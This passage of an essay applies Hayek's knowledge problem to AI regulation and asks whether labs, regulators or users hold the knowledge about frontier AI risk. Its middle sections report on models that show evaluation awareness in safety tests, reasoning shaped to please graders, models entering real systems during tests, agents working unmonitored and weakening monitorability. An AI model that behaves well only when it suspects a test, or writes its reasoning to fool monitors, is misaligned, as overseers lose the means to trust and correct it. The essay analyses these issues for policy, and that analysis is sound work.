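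Hayek also worried about vague wording in laws. He wrote in 1944 that as planning spreads, laws refer more and more to what is "fair" or "reasonable", which leaves the decision to a judge or an official. This complicates Dickinson's preference for courts, because negligence law also relies on a standard of reasonable care. However, Hayek was criticizing planning laws, and courts have had a long time to work out what reasonable care means for drivers and doctors. They have had much less time to do so for AI developers, who might find a published technical standard more predictable.

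**Is the rule worth its cost?** A rule that passes the first stage can still be a bad one, and Hayek expected rules on production methods to be wise "only in exceptional cases". They raise costs and limit experiment. He thought economists should presume against them because people almost always underestimate the total cost, and because one part of it, the loss of new developments, "can never be fully taken into account". But he also held that one can judge a ban on phosphorus matches, like most factory legislation, only by comparing its costs with its gains, and that no general principle can settle the matter. In his view, the knowledge problem is a reason to expect high costs from a safety rule, but someone still has to compare those costs with the gains.

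Regulators may know more than Hayek's followers suggest. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who reviewed regulations in the Obama White House, thinks they have a lot of information and are "hardly making a stab in the dark", according to the blog post *Cass Sunstein on Regulatory Analysis and the Knowledge Problem*. He also thinks Hayek's followers are right to stress how much a government may not know. Both points seem right, and which matters more probably depends on the age of the technology. Regulators have decades of experience with factory machinery, but little evidence about the costs or benefits of limiting a new kind of AI model.

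Hayek also wanted rules to last. In his 1944 book, he accepted factory laws if lawmakers intended them to be permanent, because people could then rely on them. That fits badly with the pilot schemes and sunset clauses that Kiesling and Lee recommend, and with a technology that changes every few months. Hayek doesn't really resolve this, since he wrote in the same book that competition needs a "continuously adjusted" legal framework. A rule with a fixed expiry date may be a fair compromise, because people know how long it will last, even if they don't know what will replace it.

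Hayek's last big work on law, *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982, first published in three volumes between 1973 and 1979), is stricter and describes just rules as mostly prohibitions. Butler (2026), in *Hayek's Law, Legislation and Liberty*, explains that Hayek wanted to leave people so free within these rules because somebody has to be able to try a new way of doing things, which others will drop if it fails and copy if it works. Makovi (2016), in *The Freedom of the Prices*, quotes passages in which Hayek objects to agencies that issue special commands and permissions, and says that majorities should not prescribe what individuals must do. Makovi concludes that most "command-and-control" regulation, which prescribes the steps firms must take, fails Hayek's test.

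That reading of the late work is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier books. A duty to take special precautions with poisons is an order to do something, and Hayek did not object to it in 1944. Even on the strict reading, the state may stop people from intruding on what Hayek calls the "protected domains" of others, and poisoning someone would presumably count as intruding. The strict reading mainly limits how far the state may tell people what precautions to take.

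### Does technology leave people any choice?

In the 1940s many planners claimed that modern technology had made planning inevitable. Hayek called this a myth and responded to the arguments for it one at a time.

Hayek rejected the argument that mass production favours big firms so strongly that every industry must end up with one or a few giants, leaving people to choose only between private monopoly and state control. He concluded that in social evolution "nothing is inevitable but thinking makes it so". He cited an official American inquiry of 1941 that had found little evidence for the argument. He also reasoned that if technology caused monopoly, monopoly should have appeared first in the most advanced economies. Instead, it appeared first in the United States and Germany, which were then young industrial countries, and Germany had deliberately promoted cartels since 1878. British industry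 remained mostly competitive until the country turned to tariffs in 1931.

This history may not apply to frontier AI, where there may be so few labs because leading models are so expensive to build. But that would not help the accelerationists, because Hayek says the price system works only if producers have to adapt to prices and can't control them. He thought that leaving planning to the monopolies of each industry was in many respects even worse than central direction. He warned that once an industry reaches that point, the only alternative to restoring competition is state control, which has to become more and more detailed to be effective.

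Some planners argued that modern life had become too complex to run without a central authority. Hayek argued that a single board could manage a simple economy, but that an economy depends more on prices as it becomes more complex. He conceded that competition doesn't solve many of the problems that come from people living close together in towns. Bayeslord's complaint that society is too complex for anyone to write rules for it resembles Hayek's argument about complexity, but Hayek was arguing against central direction, and he defended factory laws in the same book.

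Hayek also considered technology that works only if everyone has to use it. He suggested that British firms might make a better and cheaper car than American ones if everyone in Britain had to drive the same model. He was willing to give up that gain, or wait for it, because nobody can predict which variety will lead to something better. If the state forces one model on everyone, future progress depends on what a few people happen to know now. He held this view even where compulsion seemed to have only advantages.

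Hayek would forgo a gain that compulsion would bring, so accelerationists can fairly quote him against a government that chooses one kind of AI for everyone. This passage doesn't support people who want to give up some of AI's benefits for safety, because the sacrifice Hayek describes is for freedom and variety.

But Hayek rejects the idea that technology is an outside force that can compel us to use new knowledge in a particular way. Inventions give people power, and people remain responsible for how they use it. He was answering planners, but his reply works just as well against anyone who defends fast AI development on the grounds that nobody can stop it. If people have a choice, accelerationists need to show that going fast is a good one. Hayek also thought that modern technology made the power of a planning authority "infinitely more dangerous", which is a reason to worry about a government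 that takes control of powerful AI.

Hayek was also wary of technical experts. He said almost any expert's ideal could come true fairly soon if everyone made it their only aim, and that experts who can't get their way are tempted by planning. In 1960 he added that people are too ready to leave decisions to an expert who knows just one aspect of a problem. AI safety researchers should take this seriously if they want other people to make large sacrifices for their own concern, and so should AI engineers who want society to put faster progress ahead of everything else.

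### Did Hayek concede too much?

The libertarian economist Walter Block, in his 1996 article *Hayek's Road to Serfdom*, calls Hayek "lukewarm, at best" in his support for free markets. Block's main complaint is that Hayek has no firm principle, such as a ban on starting the use of force, for deciding where government must stop. Block argues that if adults agree on a 100-hour work week, it is nobody else's business. He thinks working hours fell because people became more productive, and that legislators took the credit.

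Block also shows that Hayek made these concessions deliberately. In April 1945 Hayek took part in a radio discussion with two University of Chicago professors, Krueger and Merriam, who asked him about a legal limit on working hours. He said such a limit was compatible with his views if governments didn't carry it too far, and that his objection was "not one of principle but one of degree". He would also have permitted a single minimum wage for all industries, though he thought it unwise. He opposed different minimum wages for different industries, because wages would then no longer guide people from one trade to another. Krueger remarked that Hayek allowed far more public planning than most of his American readers had assumed.

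Block makes two arguments about externalities. First, he says that if the state should pay for every benefit that people can't charge for, it will have to subsidise window boxes, soap and smiling. This is a fair warning, although Hayek wanted government to step in only where the gap between private and social benefit becomes important. Second, Block argues that property law can deal with pollution. If a man may not dump rubbish on his neighbour's lawn, he should not be allowed to burn it and let the soot land there. Block blames governments for failing to enforce this and wants them to fine or imprison offenders.

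Block, Hayek's libertarian critic, wants the state to be tougher than Hayek does on harm to bystanders. His remedy works only if someone can trace the soot to a chimney and a penalty can deter the damage or put it right. But someone who follows Block can't use regulators' lack of knowledge to argue that AI companies should be free to impose risks on strangers.

*If You Give the State an Inch, It Will Take a Mile* (2017), published by the Foundation for Economic Education, quotes the passage on poisonous substances with dismay. Its author, who writes for the Pacific Legal Foundation, replies that no intervention is neutral and that small interventions grow. Her example is an American rule that would have extended overtime pay to people earning up to about $48,000 a year. She argues that it would have hurt young workers, who get promoted by working long hours. That may be so, but Hayek never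 claimed that such rules affect everyone alike. He acknowledged that factory laws have short-run effects on particular people, which lawmakers may well foresee, and asked only that these effects not be the purpose of the law.

Hayek gives some support to the claim that small interventions grow. He said that planning is not a medicine one can take in small doses, but he meant planning that replaces competition, and he listed the poison laws separately. The author's example also weakens her claim that the state is incapable of self-restraint, because she reports that opposition killed the overtime rule before it took effect.

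### Discoveries nobody can list

Israel Kirzner, an economist at New York University and one of Andreessen's patron saints, offers the accelerationists better support than Hayek does, because he applied the knowledge problem to regulation as well as planning, which Hayek had mostly not done. He took up the subject in the 1970s in an essay, *The Perils of Regulation*, which he reprinted in 1985. In *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, he describes his aim as restating and extending Hayek's insight.

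In *Competition, Regulation, and the Market Process*, Kirzner (1982) begins by arguing that markets are full of mistakes, and that they are valuable because they correct them. Many economists instead oppose regulation because they believe that markets are already close to the best possible result. If a shop charges too much, a rival can profit by charging less. If a firm makes something nobody wants, it loses money. Each mistake gives someone a reason to notice it and do better, as long as newcomers are free to enter the market.

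Kirzner argues that regulators have no comparable guide, because even a completely selfless official earns no profit by discovering his mistakes. He thinks a more serious problem is that controls may block activities nobody has thought of yet. He gives banking as an example in his 1985 book *Discovery and the Capitalist Process*, which Boudreaux (2014) quotes in *A good deal of regulation consists in creating barriers to entry*. Someone who knows he will never be allowed to open a bank may not notice an opportunity in banking that would otherwise have been obvious to him. Existing bankers may go on overlooking it too, with no queue or shortage to reveal the loss.

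Boudreaux, an economist at George Mason University, concludes that no study of a regulation can measure its full cost. A study of the minimum wage, for example, can't count the jobs that employers would have invented if there had never been a minimum wage. In *The Essential Austrian Economists*, Coyne and Boettke (2023) apply the knowledge problem to partial as well as complete planning. They add that planning also raises a problem of power, because policymakers who lack the knowledge still have to draw up a concrete plan and impose it.

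This partly closes the gap in the accelerationist argument between directing AI and limiting it. To know the full cost of a limit, a regulator would have to know what people would have discovered without it, and nobody knows that. In the tin example, the law against tin toys appeared to cost 5. But without the law, the toymaker might have discovered a way of using tin worth far more than 7, so the true cost is 5 plus some unknown amount.

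However, an unknown cost does not necessarily outweigh a law's benefits. If the law prevents harm worth 6, even a small missed discovery would make it a mistake. If it prevents harm worth 500, the missed discoveries would have to be worth more than 495. Kirzner gives no reason to expect losses that large, and by Boudreaux's reasoning nobody could measure them. Hayek knew about this cost and still wanted people to compare the costs and gains of each rule.

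If an unknown loss were enough to condemn a rule, it would also condemn the law against fraud and the liability law that Marinho and Dickinson want to keep, because every law blocks some experiments that nobody has thought of. And if nobody can list the useful discoveries that a rule prevents, the same is true of the dangerous ones. Depp and the Adam Smith Institute themselves say that AI's dangers are as hard to foresee as its uses.

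Kirzner's argument also has difficulty with harm to bystanders, because he judges regulation by how well people in the market get what they want. He says plainly that he is not making a moral claim. An entrepreneur looking for profit may find a cheaper way to make tin, or he may find that it's cheaper to tip the waste into the river. His rivals have no reason to correct the second discovery and some reason to copy it, so the corrective process that Kirzner admires doesn't start. Hayek had already made an exception for this kind of harm in 1944, when he wrote about smoke.

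Kirzner's argument is therefore strongest against rules that keep newcomers out. If officials licensed developers of advanced AI case by case, they would protect existing labs and discourage outsiders from looking for a better approach. Hayek also objected to such licences. The argument is weaker against a ban on one dangerous method, since everybody stays free to look for another. An accelerationist can use Kirzner to support a presumption against new rules, and Hayek shared that presumption. Whether a particular danger from AI is bad enough to outweigh it depends on evidence about the danger, and neither Kirzner nor Hayek claimed that his theory could replace that evidence.

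## Is knowledge about frontier AI risk dispersed or held by a few labs?

A few companies hold much of the evidence about what the most capable AI models can do and what has already gone wrong with them. That is a problem for the accelerationists' first premise, that the knowledge needed to direct AI is dispersed among many people. Hayek conceded that a suitably chosen body of experts may be best placed to command general scientific knowledge. Whether a model can help someone make a weapon looks like this kind of knowledge, since the answer is the same everywhere.

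Still, Hayek's premise that knowledge is dispersed is partly true of frontier AI. Doctors, programmers and fraudsters know things about AI models that the labs don't, and some important facts about these models are known to nobody. A government that lacks a fact may be able to get it from a lab, or may do better to leave the decision to whoever has it. If nobody has it, someone must do the research.

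### What only the labs know

Frontier labs use new models before releasing them, and they keep some for themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one it called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than the company's Claude Mythos 5. The public could not learn about Model 2 by using it, and no customer could respond to its faults by leaving. Outsiders know of it because Anthropic covered it in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

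Training also leaves a record that nobody can reconstruct from the finished model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz goes through several mistakes that Anthropic disclosed and that even daily users of Claude would not have discovered. Grading during training had put a good deal of pressure on the models' written reasoning. Monitors read that reasoning to see what a model is about to do, but a model graded on it may learn to write whatever graders like. Anthropic had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers did not intend) during a production run. Agents with access to sensitive resources had once worked unmonitored and without restrictions.

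The labs largely decide how much to publish. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which found that labs consistently report results on capability tests but not on most safety tests. When a result is missing, readers can't tell whether the lab skipped the test or withheld a poor result.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, has seen more of this private material than most outsiders. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR worked only from the internal version of the risk report and called its review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it. It cut nothing,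 but METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

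So someone who read only the public report could have reached the same verdict as METR while trusting the monitoring too much. The reason the risk was low matters because the verdict will have to be revised as models improve. If good monitoring kept the risk low, it might also keep the next model safe, but if the models were just too weak to do much damage, the risk has to be reassessed for each more capable model, and at first only the lab knows that it has one.

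METR then got much fuller access. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that METR drew on about eleven weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the change. A lab whose models speed up its research has less time to check each new model for risks.

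Readers have to take much of that estimate on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

The public version of the August risk report was less precise than the private one. It described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.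 The public wording was accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the estimate was 1.3 or just under two.

The gap also mattered for safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

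METR obtained much of what Anthropic knew but was not free to publish it. Anthropic's reasons for secrecy may be sound, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research would help every rival use it. But they don't show that the knowledge is too scattered to collect, or that people can't put it into a form a central office could use, which is the difficulty Hayek described.

There are also few places to look. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and assesses how likely they were to start operating outside their developers' control. One nonprofit carried out this pilot assessment across all four companies for one month. The pilot's weakness was that it relied on the companies' goodwill, and a company could drop out without the public hearing of it.

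But a lab that holds the records may not know what is in them. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. It then revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document on ai.rud.is. Anthropic also missed a case from January when it searched for cases in which its models had entered real systems during tests. It found the case only after assembling transcripts for METR in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts.

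A company with that much material has a small knowledge problem of its own, much as Bowles argued about the managers of large firms. An accelerationist could fairly take this as support for Hayek, but it is a reason to let more people look at the files, and leaving the lab alone would mean that fewer people do.

Where labs hold the knowledge, the natural remedy is disclosure, whether voluntary or required by law. Disclosure need not mean publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues against publishing everything because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show the material to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. That seems reasonable to the extent that evaluators can also state publicly what they had to leave out.

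### What hospitals and programmers know

Knowledge about a model becomes dispersed once people start using it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared a commercial program's warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with patient records at the University of Michigan's hospital. The program missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. It performed much worse there than its developer had reported.

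That program was far simpler than a frontier model, but the lesson probably carries over. How well a tool works in a ward depends on who the patients are, how the staff record symptoms and how many false alarms nurses will tolerate before they ignore every alert. The hospital can find these things out, but the developer mostly can't. A hospital that learns its alerts are useless can switch them off or change the setting, and another hospital with different patients may sensibly keep them. This is what Hayek meant by local knowledge, and a national office that chose one setting for every ward would make the mistake he warned against.

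A lab that runs a model as an online service can keep central logs of what people ask it, but it seldom sees the results. If a nurse asks about a dose, the lab may have the question in its logs, but the hospital knows what happened to the patient, so neither can tell from its own records whether the answer did harm.

Workarounds are even harder for those in charge to detect. Suppose a firm's only approved chatbot refuses to handle payroll files, so a clerk pastes them into his personal account with another chatbot. His colleagues will know long before the security department does. Similarly, people who trade phrasings that get a model to answer forbidden questions may know more about its weak points than the staff who wrote the restrictions.

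Incident databases are meant to bring some of this together. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, accepts reports from anyone and relies heavily on news stories. It is therefore best at recording harm that a victim can notice and trace to AI. A fraud will not appear in it if the victim never learns which chatbot the fraudster used, and neither will a near miss that a company keeps quiet. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because a hundred complaints about a product might mean that it is dangerous or only that it is popular. Telling which requires knowing how many people used it without trouble, and for online services the labs have that number.

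An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which outside security researchers had reported after auditing the code with models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). No central body had to know about the flaws before the researchers looked for them. The code was public, so anyone with a good model and enough skill could search it.

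The response was only partly decentralised. The maintainers had to prepare one fix for everybody, and they needed to keep the flaw secret until the fix was ready, because a flaw is most dangerous when attackers know of it and site owners don't. Word leaked early. Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaw before sites were repaired, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

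Much of this episode supports the accelerationists' argument. Outsiders found the flaws, and each site owner could weigh the danger of staying open against what they would lose by closing, which differs between a broadcaster and a hobbyist. A ministry could not have made those choices as well. But the owners could choose sensibly only because someone had told them about the danger, which they did not learn from prices. The flaws were also in ordinary software, so people could find and fix them by reading the code, and nobody can yet read a frontier model that way.

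**Do open-weight models spread the knowledge?** Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so outside researchers can test it as often as they like without a lab's permission. They can also examine its internal workings, or retrain it to see how easily its refusals can be removed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models as of 3 December 2026. If outsiders can study comparable models three months later, the labs' hold on the knowledge looks much weaker.

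Three months understates the delay, though, because Raschka used publicly available models for comparison. If a lab works with a new model for two months before releasing it, outsiders get something comparable five months after the lab's staff. The gap also varies by ability. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI (2026) put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

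Open weights also spread only some kinds of knowledge. They let outsiders discover what models of a certain strength can do, and this general knowledge may well apply to closed models of the same strength. But they reveal little about how another company trained its model, which of its filters failed or what its agents did last month. They also remove one source of knowledge about misuse. A lab can search its logs for people trying to make a poison with its service, but it has no logs of what people do with a downloaded model on their own computers. Relying on open weights to reveal dangerous abilities also means that criminals can get those abilities at the same time as researchers.

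### What nobody knows yet

Nobody knows some of what a regulator would most like to know. *The perilous state of frontier AI* recounts that in June 2026 METR tried to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work by itself on software tasks and could not get a result. The most troubling unknown is how models behave when they don't detect a test.

Safety evaluators put a model into situations where it could misbehave, count how often it does, and infer how it will behave in use. This works only if the model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model showed evaluation awareness in 96 per cent of cases, meaning that it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation,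 a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and the model never misbehaves. If it can't tell a test from real work, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such situations. Now suppose it suspects a test in 960 of the 1,000, and that suspicion alone is enough to make it behave. Then only the other 40 tests carry any information, and with the same results and the same confidence, the upper limit rises to about 7 per cent, more than twenty times higher.

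The second assumption is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and a model that believes it may behave no differently. But evaluators can't easily find out whether it does by running more tests of the same kind, because the model may suspect those too. Anthropic's August report lists, among the limits of its argument, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. In this case, the lab, the government and the outside testers all lack the same information.

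The institute's work also shows how much a public body can learn about a specialist subject. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) mainly on 25 interviews with experts from labs, government, charities and universities, a literature review and internal analysis. They concluded that the means of overseeing AI were likely to erode unless someone intervened. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* on tests of unreleased models. They found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent were weakening, as forecast in May, and that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

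Experts also find it hard to tell which research would fill these gaps. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about one time in 25, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. The model may therefore have some ability to judge proposals, but not much. Wang (2026) repeated the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and found that two newer models scored close to chance and a third scored below it.

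People match the TASTE labels about 77 per cent of the time, so they disagree with them on nearly one pair in four. The labels are also opinions about proposals, and nobody has carried out all the research to see which ideas worked, so experts could agree perfectly and still be wrong. The result suggests that a government could not rely on a panel, or a model, to tell it which projects to fund, though it does not measure how much is unknown about AI safety.

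Similarly, *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that AI judges agreed less with a human panel's ranking of research proposals than individual human reviewers did. A model could give proposals scores close to the panel's average and still put them in the wrong order, and the order is what matters to a funder who can afford only one.

Neither a ministry nor a market can use knowledge that doesn't exist, so the remedy is research. Hayek's case for competition in funding that research is quite good. If experts disagree about which safety proposals are promising, several funders with different tastes will probably miss fewer good ones than a single committee would. This is a reason to have many research programmes, but it does little to settle whether a lab should release a model in the meantime.

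Accelerationists would answer, with some justification, that release is a form of research. A model doing a customer's real accounts is less likely to treat the task as a test than one in a laboratory, so ordinary use may reveal behaviour that evaluations miss. But a lab can get part of this benefit by watching how its own staff use a model before release. And people learn from a release only if somebody notices what went wrong, which becomes less likely as monitoring weakens.

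### Can officials use what the labs know?

The best reply accelerationists could make is that a few labs do hold the knowledge, but an official could not use it. A researcher who has watched many training runs may sense that one is going badly before she can explain why, which is the kind of knack Hayek had in mind in 1968. Even what she can write down soon goes out of date, because the lab has moved on to another model by the time an agency has collected the information, understood it and drafted a rule.

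Some of the evidence favours this reply. Anthropic's August report described its models as they stood on 15 July, and METR's review of the misalignment section came out fourteen weeks later, on 20 October. Outside testers sometimes get only days to examine a new model before its release, according to thenote.app. Documents also seem to be a poor substitute for working inside the company. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic would have had little reason to do this if a report could tell evaluators everything they need to know. Even with this access, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about what the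 evidence showed.

But the same arrangement is also evidence that tacit knowledge can move between organizations when people do. Anthropic compared it to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners have not prevented every bank failure, but they learn things that no quarterly form would contain. A government can do this with five labs, though it never could with every tin user in the world.

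Some of this knowledge also goes out of date faster than the rest. A measurement of what one model can do may be out of date in three months. How a company monitors its agents, who can overrule a safety team and whether it notices its own mistakes change more slowly. Anthropic's classifier gap lasted eleven months, so an inspector who took half a year to find it would still have been useful. The case from January was still in the files in August. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly concludes from METR's experience that periodically assessing a whole company looks more promising than testing models one at a time.

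How much an official needs to know depends on what she wants to do. If she wants to tell researchers how to train a model, Hayek's argument is close to decisive, because she would need their tacit skill and would need it immediately. She needs to know far less to check whether a lab's monitoring works or to require the lab to report a failed filter. She can also require access to a new model when the lab's staff start using it, which would remove much of the delay in learning about it.

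A harder problem is that the people who hold the knowledge have a stake in how outsiders judge it. Dickinson's worry about regulatory capture may extend to evaluators. Chan and Huamani note that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but the labs supply its access and computing credits. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests during the October assessment. Under the newer terms Сизов describes, the company can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

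The claim that labs' knowledge is tacit is also a problem for the labs. If a company's staff believe that a model is safe but can't explain why in a way that outsiders could check, the public has only their word for it. Hayek's shipper could leave his reasons unspoken because a wrong guess about an empty hold cost him his own money. If a lab is wrong about a dangerous model, the harm may fall on people who never dealt with the lab.

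## Does AI itself weaken the knowledge problem?

Accelerationists expect AI to surpass human intelligence, and they also hold that no central authority can know enough to direct it. Verdon and Bayeslord's argument for the second belief is in tension with the first, because it assumes that planners need models simple enough for people to read. An AI that reasons better than people do would not need such models. Andreessen's manifesto has a similar tension, since he writes that the centre "knows nothing" but also calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi quote that phrase in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) as an example of the myths that surround AI.

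In August 2026 the Financial Times commentator Martin Sandbu argued that if AI lives up to even part of its promise, it could make a socialist planned economy realistic for the first time. INDEP, a network that favours democratic planning, reprinted part of his column in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). Streetwise Professor's scornful reply, *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, repeats Hayek's point that the information planners need is dispersed, local and often tacit (people have it but can't put it into words).

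An accelerationist can reconcile the two beliefs by distinguishing intelligence from knowledge. A genius who walks into a tin warehouse still doesn't know which customer needs the tin most. The AI company Thinking Machines made this argument in July 2026, writing that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is tacit, local, fleeting and private (quoted in DBx, 2026, on the blog Cafe Hayek).

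Anyone who gives this answer accepts that AI will be very good at general knowledge, such as science, and claims only that it will lack local knowledge. That concession weakens the case against steering AI, because much of what a safety regulator needs to know is general. The answer also depends on local knowledge staying local, which economists disagree about.

### Lange's computer

Oskar Lange, who had proposed that a planning board find prices by trial and error, revisited the idea in 1967 in *The Computer and the Market*. Hayek and his colleague Lionel Robbins had objected that nobody could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy. Lange now answered, "so what's the trouble?", saying that a computer would solve them in less than a second. He called the market a pre-electronic computing device, and a poor one, because it is slow, its prices may swing back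 and forth without settling, and every price change along the way makes some people richer and others poorer.

He also made concessions that his critics seldom mention. He wrote that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and that the market had a "much broader working capacity" for handling them. He expected socialist countries to go on selling consumer goods through markets, where results would have to confirm the computer's forecasts.

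No country properly tested computerized central planning. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* (2026), Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, but they balked at the cost, more than a trillion in today's dollars. Chile's socialist government began a smaller version in 1971, which ended with the coup of 1973. The IMF's magazine, F&D (2025), describes it as paradoxical that the Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution took off, but the Soviets never built Glushkov's network, so the collapse doesn't show whether it would have worked.

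An ordinary laptop can now solve thousands of equations, but finding the numbers to put into them is harder. Peter Boettke makes this point in "Hayek and Technosocialism", an essay in Niemietz's *Hayek's Nobel* (2024). Lange had relied on equations from a 1908 paper by the Italian economist Enrico Barone. They contain technical coefficients, such as how much tin is needed to make a can by the cheapest method. Barone himself thought it "frankly inconceivable" that a ministry could work out the cheapest methods in advance, so it would have to experiment, as firms do.

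Collecting the numbers also takes a lot of communication. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013) compares a planner who receives one message from each person with a market in which people respond to one another over many rounds. In some situations, the planner needs exponentially more information than the market to reach an efficient result. For example, the value of one good to a buyer may depend on which others he gets. Twenty goods make over a million possible bundles, and forty make over a trillion. He can't report what each bundle is worth to him, but he can say which he would choose at today's prices. Faster computers help little, because every extra good doubles the length of the report.

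This result supports Hayek against a planner who sends out one questionnaire, but less strongly against one who keeps asking, as Lange's board would have done by adjusting its prices. An AI that could talk to every household every day would make repeated questioning easy, so the result supports interaction more than private ownership.

### Who should own the café?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most careful case that AI favours central control. They define transformative AI as AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can do, and ask how it would change who makes decisions. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, as a café chain might. Decision rights follow ownership, so whoever owns a café decides what to do in situations the contract doesn't cover.

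The three parties first agree on who owns what. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce something and bargain over the proceeds. Each party's share depends on what it adds to the others, so ownership affects how hard each party tries.

The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each of the three what they add on average if they arrive in random order. A manager arrives last in a third of the possible orders and second, after headquarters, in a sixth. In the remaining half she arrives before headquarters and adds only what she could produce alone, because in the model the two managers can't team up without headquarters.

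Suppose a week of her effort adds 60 when she and headquarters run her café, and 30 when she runs it alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the ratio of the second number to the first local autonomy, α, which here is one half. Suppose also that her effort is worth λ times as much when headquarters can direct both cafés together, and that λ is 3, which makes it worth 180. Her reward when all three are present is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it can be left out. If she owns her café, she earns a sixth of 60 plus half of 30 for the week, which is 25. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can do nothing alone, but she earns a sixth of 180, which is 30. She therefore tries harder under central ownership, and so does headquarters. In general, central ownership produces more whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α, which is 2.5 in this example.

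Hayek's argument applies when headquarters can own the ovens but not the managers' knowledge. The second café is then useless to headquarters without the second manager, so the first manager's bargain no longer includes the gain from coordination. Her week earns her a sixth of 60, or 10, compared with 25 if she owns the café, so the managers should own their cafés.

AI can reverse this by turning what a manager knows into something that headquarters can own and copy. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, it does so by making old records readable, learning skills from recordings of experts at work, and finding patterns that no person knew, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments. A shopkeeper used to know best which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts in Bentonville can now learn this from till data. Once the knowledge can be moved, headquarters can own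 both it and the cafés, and the manager's reward goes back up to 30.

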